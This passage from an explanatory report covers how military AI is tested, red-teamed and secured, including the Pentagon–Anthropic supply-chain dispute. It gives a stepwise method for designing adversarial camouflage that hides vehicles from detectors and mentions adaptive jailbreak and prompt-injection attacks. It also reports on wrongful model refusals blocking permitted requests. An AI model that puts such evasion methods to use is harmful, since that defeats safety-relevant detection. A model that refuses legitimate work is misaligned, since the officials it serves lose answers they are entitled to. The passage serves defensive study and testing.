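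An update can also raise a system's total score while making it worse for some users. Suppose the old version of the sorter found 940 of the 1,000 vehicles and a new version finds 950. The new version may have found 40 that the old one missed, but missed 30 that the old one found. If those 30 are all fuel tankers, analysts watching a fuel depot are worse off with the new version. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions photograph by photograph as well as by total score.

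### What 300 clean trials can support

Some failures should be so rare that testers expect to see none. Suppose they order a drone to abandon its mission 300 times and it obeys every time. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, and by convention testers treat a value of p as ruled out if it would make their clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they can't rule out is therefore given by:

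(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1 per cent. A single failure in the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6 per cent. Supporting a claim of under 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials, which is expensive if each trial is a flight.

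The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the system does not change afterwards. Three hundred orders to one drone on one calm afternoon are much weaker evidence than 300 spread over many drones and days.

An attacker breaks the assumption that trials match real use. If an enemy jams the radio link, the order to stop may never arrive, and the failure rate could be 100 per cent no matter how many trials the testers ran without jamming.

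Random testing can miss image patterns that an attacker would find. Suppose an enemy could paint a lorry's roof in a million patterns, and a classifier misses the lorry with 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000. Testers who try 300 random patterns have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If they then claim that the failure rate is under 1 per cent, they will be right for random patterns. But an enemy with a copy of the classifier can try 30,000 patterns in software, with a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. The enemy can then paint that pattern on every lorry, and the classifier will miss them all.

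Real attackers do better than random guessing because they can use each result to choose the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, and attackers who adapted in this way broke most of them.

The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that validating a model only in normal conditions gives no evidence about how it behaves when an adversary is present. It recommends using software to search simulations for failures, such as those caused by poor GPS signals or adversarial images, before anyone fields the system. Such a search still supports only a limited claim, such as "four specialists with a copy of the model found no way to hide a lorry in three weeks", but an official can compare that effort with the effort a particular enemy could make.

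For some models, researchers can replace the search for attacks with a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a set amount to each pixel will alter the model's answer. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has thought of, but the usual limits are far too small to cover a painted roof.

### Evasion attacks on image recognition

Evasion means altering what a model sees so that it gives the wrong answer, without altering the model. An attacker with the model, or a good copy, can design a pattern to hide a lorry roughly as follows:

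1. Run a picture of the lorry through the detector and record its confidence that a vehicle is present, say 92 per cent.
2. Calculate, for each pixel in the area to be painted, whether a lighter or darker shade would lower that confidence.
3. Shift all those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeat until the detector no longer reports a vehicle.
4. Do the same across pictures taken from many heights, angles and kinds of light, so that the pattern still works when the lorry moves.
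5. Print the pattern and attach it to the lorry.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) sorts attacks on image-recognition systems by how much of the object they alter. Changes too small for people to notice work well against classifiers, which label a whole image, but generally less well against detectors, which also locate objects. Patches are stronger but tend to be conspicuous. Camouflage over the whole surface gives the attacker the most freedom, though patterns designed in a simulator may not work on real vehicles.

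An attacker can target several steps in an object detector, which marks many possible boxes in an image, gives each a confidence score, and then deletes boxes that seem to show the same object. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a patch that attacks all three steps at once by lowering the scores, moving the boxes and disrupting the removal of duplicates. The paper reports a high success rate against several common detectors in difficult physical conditions. The patch's pattern is blended into ordinary clothing, though the paper acknowledges that it could look more natural.

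In one of the best-known physical studies, first released in 2017, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In every laboratory image and 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car, a classifier misread it as the sign they had chosen. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a plastic turtle and photographed it 100 times from different angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. An attacker can therefore make a classifier label a harmless-looking object as a weapon, which matters as much to an army as an attack that hides a lorry from the classifier.

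Recent work is closer to military conditions. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) deals with cameras that look almost straight down, as the photograph sorter's do, and limits the decals to colours that real ink can produce. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch meant to fool infrared detectors by using materials that give off different amounts of heat. Infrared cannot be assumed safe by itself, but adding an infrared camera to an ordinary one would still make an attack harder, because the same lorry would have to fool both.

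All of this is evidence that the attacks are possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would work in a war, where mud, shadow, smoke and distance might ruin a carefully designed pattern. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, says that researchers have not practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. It therefore calls the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown" in *SABER*, the web page of a programme set up to fill this gap.

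### Red-teaming battlefield systems

A red team is a group with permission to attack its own side's systems as an enemy would. NIST's definition, which DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) repeats, adds that a red team's purpose is to improve security by showing the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders.

The Pentagon had tested autonomous vehicles under simulated attack before SABER. In late 2023, American, British and Australian teams ran a trial of robotic ground vehicles in South Australia, where Australian scientists simulated attacks through electronic warfare, optical sensors and navigation signals (Cooper, 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*). A Pentagon official called this "rigorous red teaming", but the announcement gave no failure rates.

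SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a 24-month programme to build an exemplary red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, its manager, the army officer Nathaniel Bastian, said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the timing of the system's calls to the model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes the team's plan for two nine-month exercises to potential contractors.

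| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Drive itself across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| **Red team's aim** | Reduce its average speed | Make the mission fail |
| **Sensors** | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a measure of vegetation | Optical, perhaps thermal |
| **Attacker's opportunity** | The vehicle follows predictable paths | An attack can come from any direction |

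Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The programme scores the red team with one number:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T is the time needed to create the attack and C is the cost, both scaled to a common range. The θ values are weights that add up to one. The month 1 experiment sets the baseline, and the targets for the next three experiments are 10, 20 and 40 per cent above it.

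Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.5, while T is 0.6 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, the denominator is 0.5 and R is 2. To reach the final target of 2.8, the red team could slow the vehicle to about 1.4 kilometres an hour with the same time and cost, or leave the speed at 10 and cut time and cost by 43 per cent. An army would respond to these two results very differently, so it needs all three components as well as the score. The slides also call 1/R a proxy for security risk, which is confusing because 1/R falls as the attacks improve.

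According to Bastian's slides, in March 2025 the department lacked testing grounds for AI red teams, adequate tools, tactics, and guidelines for certifying the teams. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise would end around March 2027 and the drone exercise around the end of 2027. As of early December 2026, no results appear to be public.

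### Crowdsourced tests of chatbots

DARPA limits its SABER exercises to discriminative AI, which classifies or detects things, so they exclude language models (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 2025). The DoD has tested chatbots separately, by inviting large groups of people to find faults.

The CDAO, the department's AI office, ran its first "bias bounty" from 29 January to 27 February 2024 to find unknown risks in language models, according to Akin's *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty Focused on Unknown Risks* (2024). It later ran a medical exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, used fictional patients to test three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They produced over 800 findings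 of possible vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics, as DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes biases* (2025) reported.

The exercise is good evidence that the faults exist, since clinicians are likely to recognise a dangerous summary, but it gives little idea of how common they are. The 800 findings would come to 8 per cent of conversations if each of the 200 participants held 50, but 40 per cent if each held ten. The department withheld the names of the models and most details of the findings, so outsiders can't check whether later versions fixed the faults.

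Testers can make a count of faults more useful by turning the faults into a fixed test. The CDAO planned to build benchmark data sets from the exercise for judging future suppliers, along with a playbook for other offices. An office can use a benchmark to compare two models on the same questions. Suppliers may eventually train their models to pass it, so the office will need new questions and testers.

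### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

Test results become less useful as an AI system or its operating conditions change. The Department of Defense notes that AI systems may change continually while in use, through updated training data, new models or a different technical approach. Conditions can also change while the model stays the same, such as when an enemy buys a new type of lorry.

To catch drift, the photograph unit could look through unsorted photographs by hand each week until it has 200 that show vehicles, then count how many the sorter had found. At the approved rate of 94 per cent, the sorter should find about 188. Suppose the unit raises an alarm if the sorter found fewer than 180. While the sorter is working normally, a false alarm would occur by chance about once in two years. If its true rate fell to 90 per cent, the unit would have a 44 per cent chance of noticing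 in any one week and about a 90 per cent chance within four weeks. A larger sample would let the unit notice sooner but would take more of the analysts' time.

The result of this check, like the accuracy figure for the drone that mislabelled ambulances, would barely change under a small, deliberate attack, such as hiding five particular lorries among 1,000 vehicles a day. The unit would do better to compare the sorter's answers with another source, such as ground reports, and investigate places where the two repeatedly disagree.

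Investigators need logs that record the model version, the photograph or its hash, the model's answer, the confidence score and what the analyst decided. If somebody later discovers a pattern that hides lorries from the model, staff can use the logs to find every photograph from the affected period and run it through a corrected model.

An agency could sensibly require a retest whenever one of these things happens:

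- the model, its retrieved documents or the software under it changes
- the system moves to a new region, season, camera or type of user
- the weekly check raises an alarm
- researchers publish a new attack that could apply to the system
- a set period passes without any of the others

The unit can automate most of the retest if it keeps its labelled photographs, but someone must update them so that the unit tests the sorter on current lorries.

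### The assessment framework and the official test methods

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act gives the main job of standardising these assessments to a team under the CDAO, with members from the armed services and other parts of the department. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces the timetable:

- **1 June 2026:** the team exists
- **1 January 2027:** the secretary has named organisations to lead on different uses of AI
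- **1 June 2027:** the team finishes the assessment framework
- **1 January 2028:** the department has assessed all its major AI systems

The framework must include performance standards, documentation, test procedures, security requirements, a procedure for reusing other agencies' assessments, and compliance with ethical principles. This gives responsible AI some statutory support, which it has mostly lacked, although the act doesn't define how to measure compliance.

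A "major" system must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. It must also have at least 500 users in the department each year and support military operations or the department's other work. The photograph sorter, with its 12 analysts, would not qualify, and neither would a drone classifier with 200 operators, even though its mistakes could kill people.

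Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) argue in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. They accept that the law needs some cut-off, but want Congress to ask how the department will assess these systems. They also criticise undefined terms such as "governance structures", and a timetable much slower than the release of new models. A supplier that releases a version every 45 days would release 16 between the act's passage and the 2028 deadline. A framework that sets out how to test any new version could still keep up, so the framework's value will depend on whether the team writes repeatable procedures or assesses each model once.

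The White House asked for quicker results in NSPM-11, which gave the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standard TEVV methods for national security AI. The methods must cover checking that systems meet requirements and maintaining high-security systems. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate" and allows classified versions, so outsiders may never see the methods. It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The range could supply the testing ground that Bastian found missing.

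### The cuts at the operational test office

The Pentagon also has an independent check on its weapons testers. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of these tests, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after failures such as M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam.

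On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) reports that an internal review found redundant, non-essential functions that went beyond what the law required and hindered the quick delivery of the best systems. Hegseth expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. That November, he gave a broader reason for his acquisition reforms: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

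Some former officials thought the staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office might weaken its second opinions without affecting safety, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). The department's case for the cuts is reasonable if the office's extra checks rarely found anything important, because the services still test their own weapons and soldiers waiting for better equipment are also at risk.

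GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some had finished testing, merged or ended. Staff told GAO that they each had more programmes than before, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that the loss of expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults.

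The office closed its directorate for emerging technologies and lost expertise in electronic warfare, two changes that matter particularly for AI. Electronic warfare is one of SABER's four methods of attack, and the office is one of SABER's partners. But it also set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of its other parts. DOT&E wrote in its *2025 Annual Report* that testing had to keep pace with autonomy and AI.

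Members of the armed services committees replied to the department in a letter of 12 August 2026, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They objected that the department had never supplied an analysis to justify the cuts or the promised savings, and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They also complained that all the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Those reports are one of the few ways the public can learn whether a weapon, with or without AI, works in realistic conditions.

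GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught, so the critics' case is about risk. The lack of a known failure is only weak evidence against that case, because a smaller office documents fewer faults even when just as many exist.

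## What can a government demand of the companies that supply its AI?

Government testers often work on a model that a company made and may still control. The supplier holds the training data, decides what the model should refuse to do and employs the people best placed to tamper with it. If the supplier also hosts the model, it can change or withdraw it. The agency is still responsible for the system, even though the supplier does part of the security work. One break-in at a supplier can affect every agency that uses its model.

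### What an agency can inspect

How well a government unit can check and control a model depends largely on where the model runs. If the unit holds the weights on its own server, it can hash and scan the file and refuse updates. With a model hosted by the supplier, it sees only the answers and has little evidence beyond the supplier's assurance that the model is the same one it tested last month.

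| What the agency wants to check | Weights on its own server | Supplier's hosted service | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is the one it tested | Yes, with a hash | No | A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes |
| Software components | Yes, from a component list and its own scans | Only from the supplier's list | An outside assessor's report |
| The supplier's test results | Yes, and it can repeat many of the tests | Yes, and it can repeat many of the tests | Its own unpublished test questions |
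| Training data | Usually not | Usually not | A certificate or a summary of sources |
| The supplier's staff and internal security | Partly | Partly | Audits and security clearances |

Suppliers treat training data as a trade secret, so the agency has to live with some risk that a commercial model is poisoned.

An agency that uses a hosted model can at least check for unannounced changes. It could send the same 200 questions every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. This would probably reveal that the model had been replaced, but it could easily miss a change that affects one rare subject.

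A lawsuit between the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made one such purchase unusually public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude reaches national security systems. Anthropic hands over a finished model, and cloud providers and the department test each new version before approving it. They give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs the tests nor sees the department's prompts. It can't update a model already in place, so to change anything it must deliver a complete replacement, which is then tested again.

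### Section 1513 and contractor certification

The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), ordered the defence secretary to write a security framework for the companies that develop, store or host the department's AI. The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. It protects the model weights, source code, training methods, data and evaluation software.

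The secretary must then make the framework binding on suppliers by amending the defence procurement rules or taking similar action. As far as possible, he must build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, which has three levels of strictness, defence contractors show that they protect sensitive government information on their own networks.

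CMMC would need to be extended substantially to serve the purpose of section 1513, because it protects the government's information rather than the company's product. A supplier could earn a good CMMC rating for the network that holds its Pentagon paperwork and still protect its model weights poorly on another network.

The strictest requirements apply to the most capable models, which hostile states most want to steal. Their suppliers would have to protect them much as national security systems are protected. This is hard for a company that sells the same model to the public. If one copy of the weights is in a guarded military data centre and another serves commercial customers, a thief will target the second. The framework would have to cover the supplier's commercial operation too, or the military would have to use a different model.

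Congress saw that the requirements could be expensive, so it told the secretary to fit them to each supplier's role and to weigh the security gained against any slowdown in AI development.

The section requires a progress report to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but sets no deadline for the framework or the procurement rule. As of early December 2026, no framework or draft rule appears to be public, so an office buying a model currently has to write its own security terms.

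### Banned suppliers

Some suppliers are excluded whatever terms they accept. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* gave the department 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems and devices. The ban also covers High Flyer, the Chinese firm behind DeepSeek, and any company in which High Flyer owns at least 20 per cent. Contractors may not use the banned AI to perform a defence contract, but the section does not stop them from using it for unrelated work.

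The secretary must consider, but need not impose, a ban on AI from other foreign suppliers if they are based in a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), are under unresolved control or influence from one, or are on certain US government lists. If he finds a risk and issues guidance, the prohibition extends to contractors. He can waive either prohibition case by case for research, testing, operations such as counter-terrorism, and mission-critical work, if he takes steps to reduce the risk.

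Testing cannot prove that a model has no backdoor, but a buyer can usually find out who made it. This is a reason to ban models by origin, though the method is crude, since many Chinese models may be harmless and an American one can be trained on a poisoned web page.

Even a model's origin gets harder to establish once its developer publishes the weights. Suppose a Dutch company downloads a DeepSeek model, trains it further on naval reports and sells it under a new name. The section bans "successor" AI developed by DeepSeek, but its definition doesn't clearly cover a model that somebody else adapted. An office that asks every supplier to name the base model would learn its origin before buying.

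### A bill on incident reports

A supplier may have commercial reasons not to disclose a theft. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would apply to companies that have won or sought at least $100 million in defence AI contracts. The company, or the developer of the model it uses, must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years.

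These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights. They would have to recertify this information at least every 90 days, and also report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage. They would have to tell the department within 72 hours about anything that presents an acute national security risk, and the secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

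Quick notice lets a department retest the model against the attacks that stolen weights make possible, or replace it. But the thresholds leave out small suppliers. A firm that sells a $5 million drone classifier built on its own model would not have to report a theft under the bill, although the classifier's weights might matter more on a battlefield than a chatbot's.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which was still its latest reported stage in October. If Congress does not pass it, alone or as part of another bill, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

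### The rule against supplier switch-offs

The most demanding rule, in NSPM-11, requires the government's approval before anyone switches off, degrades or alters AI that forces depend on. It applies even to a supplier that has this ability but never uses it, because agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability".

In security terms, switching a system off is an attack on availability, altering it is an attack on integrity, and degrading it can be either. Writing the rule in these terms makes sense because the effect on a soldier is the same whether the supplier, a hacker or a bankruptcy court turns the system off.

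The White House allows agencies to comply "through contractual clauses or other means", which sits badly with the word "capability". A clause can forbid a supplier to switch off a model, and a court can award damages afterwards, but the supplier still has the switch. Removing the capability takes engineering:

- **Local hosting:** the model runs on servers that the government controls, or that a cloud provider runs in a government-only region without the model supplier's access.
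- **Fixed versions:** the weights change only when the agency installs a new file that it has tested and whose hash it has recorded.
- **No remote dependence:** the software doesn't need to contact the supplier to confirm a licence, fetch settings or pass a filter.
- **Continuing rights:** the licence lets the agency keep using the version it has, even if the contract ends in a dispute.

The rule also applies to ordinary commercial practice. A provider that withdraws each version of a hosted model 90 days after release, as in the earlier example, can prevent further use of that version without any bad intention. An agency would have to negotiate a longer period, run its own copy or move critical work elsewhere.

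Independence from the supplier has drawbacks. A supplier that can't access a model can't see misuse or repair flaws, so a unit that finds a flaw has to wait for a new version and test it. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and an agency that shuts the supplier out has to do both itself. Storing the weights at more sites also creates more places to steal them from.

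Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational need, and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

The Council on Foreign Relations describes the rule as a ban on "kill switches", with contract termination as the last resort. Termination is an awkward penalty because it removes the system the rule is meant to keep available. It works only if the agency can keep the model after the contract ends or has a second supplier ready.

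### How the Pentagon came to designate Anthropic

The memorandum came out during the dispute that best illustrates its subject. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

At first, the department did not treat these limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, joined in approving Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept these two.

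| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth tells Anthropic to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he will designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth bars military contractors from any commercial activity with the company |
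| 3 March | Hegseth signs formal designations under two different statutes |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks the first designation and both February orders |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
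| 13 October | Anthropic asks the court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days of early March. The military used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC.

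### Each side's case

The department's best argument rests on accountability for war, since voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

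The technical part of the department's argument is that a supplier can build its preferences into the model, where the department can't see them. The department cited two incidents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. A commander under fire can't wait for a supplier's approval, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

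Michael said in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, which Freedom Bunker quotes, that the companies in the department's supply chain mostly develop weapons. He considers a product a risk to the supply chain if those companies can't use it to develop weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a January email he said the company's limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise, and he offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

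Anthropic also had answers about the incidents. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the refusals. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed to the department that the company had no objection to the operation.

Anthropic could also cite the government's conduct. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract terms and wrote "I think we are very close here". Hegseth had also threatened to declare the company essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a saboteur.

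### Two statutes and two rulings

The courts reached opposite results partly because Hegseth had used two laws with different wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who creates the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a covered product |
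| **Court** | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin read the first law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and found that openly insisting on contract terms was neither. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. It later abandoned that claim and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press.

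She also found procedural faults. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the record contained only a bare statement to that effect. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Lin concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for protected speech. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties.

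The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that training Claude to decline certain tasks was enough. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the department reasonably worried that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

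The majority said that it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions, and the difference in wording allows both readings. The two courts disagree more directly about Hegseth's motive. Lin found that he was punishing the company's speech, while the majority attributed his decision to the failed contract talks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, and that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks how far the court's reasoning could extend, for example to a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that cuts off service over an unpaid bill.

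Those examples are a serious problem for the majority's reading. Every developer shapes its model through training, so every developer "manipulates" it in the court's sense. The secretary would still need to find a significant risk to national security, but courts are reluctant to question that finding in wartime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit had in April weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a conflict.

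The second designation remains in force. It bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, but it does not ban the company's products across the federal government. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clauses may have to find where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop using it if the department tells them to.

As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael said in his November interview that the department does not use Claude for "war activities".

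### When is a supplier's limit a security risk?

A limit on use can be a sentence in a contract or a mechanism inside the system, and the risk depends on which.

| How the supplier applies the limit | Can it stop a system in use? | Can the agency find it beforehand? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise in the contract | Not by itself | Yes, by reading the contract | A contract term |
| Refusals trained into the model before delivery | Yes, if a request resembles a forbidden one | Mostly, by testing | Both |
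| A filter that checks each request | Yes | Only if the agency controls the filter | A security risk if the supplier controls it |
| Remote power to disable or replace the model | Yes, at any moment | Not by testing the model | A security risk |

Anthropic had no remote access to the version of Claude on national security systems. The monitoring tool there recorded risk scores that the company couldn't see, and could not block anything. Lin's order describes the two limits as purely contractual, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them. The D.C. Circuit relied on the company's acknowledgement that it trains restrictions into Claude. Both findings can be right if Anthropic can't change a delivered model but could train a new restriction into the next one. In that case, the main security question concerns trained refusals.

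Trained refusals are a legitimate worry because testing can miss rare ones. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000. Testers who try 300 requests have a 74 per cent chance of seeing none of these refusals, but a headquarters that sends 500 requests a day would get one about every two days. A wrongful refusal affects the officer waiting for an answer in the same way whatever the motive behind it, and on this point the majority's reasoning matches ordinary security practice.

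Good security practice would also favour the least burdensome adequate remedy. The department could ask each supplier for a written list of what it has trained the model to refuse, and test the model on thousands of requests close to those subjects. It could keep using the approved version until the next one passes, and have a second model or a manual procedure ready. These steps would help protect against faulty refusals in any supplier's model. They conflict somewhat with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, since each new version gives the supplier another chance to change the model's behaviour.

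An agency that still dislikes the terms can buy from another supplier, and Lin's rulings left the department free to do so. The better argument for a formal designation is that declining a contract leaves Claude in the products of hundreds of contractors. Lin replied that the department had not raised this concern in its original memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already address risky subcontractors. The concern is a fair reason to tell contractors what they may use in a particular weapon, but it doesn't explain a ban covering all their defence work, including routine paperwork.

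It is also hard to treat such limits as a security risk in themselves when other suppliers' contracts contain similar ones. OpenAI's contracts with the department prohibit mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to a July 2026 company statement reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil the following month. OpenAI's terms may differ from Anthropic's in their wording and in who decides whether a use is prohibited. If those differences explain why the two companies were treated differently, the dispute was over contract terms rather than security.

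A supplier's limit on how its model is used can also be useful safety information. The department's own reliability principle calls for well-defined uses and testing within them. A supplier that warns that its model can't safely choose targets alone is like a manufacturer that publishes an aircraft's maximum load. The department may reject the warning, but it would then need its own test results to justify the use.

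The surveillance limit is mostly about what the government should be allowed to do to its citizens, which testing cannot settle. A legislature is better placed to decide this than companies or defence officials. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Such laws would bind the department whichever supplier it chose.

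## What can still go wrong when an AI system is secure?

A government could own every AI model it uses, deny every supplier access to them and still do harm. A security authorization does not establish that a system's answers are right or fair, that its users know when to doubt them, or that an official has the legal power to act on them. In its report on NIST's plans for incident response, MeriTalk also notes that a technically secure system can cause harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions.

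### A Patriot battery and a friendly aircraft

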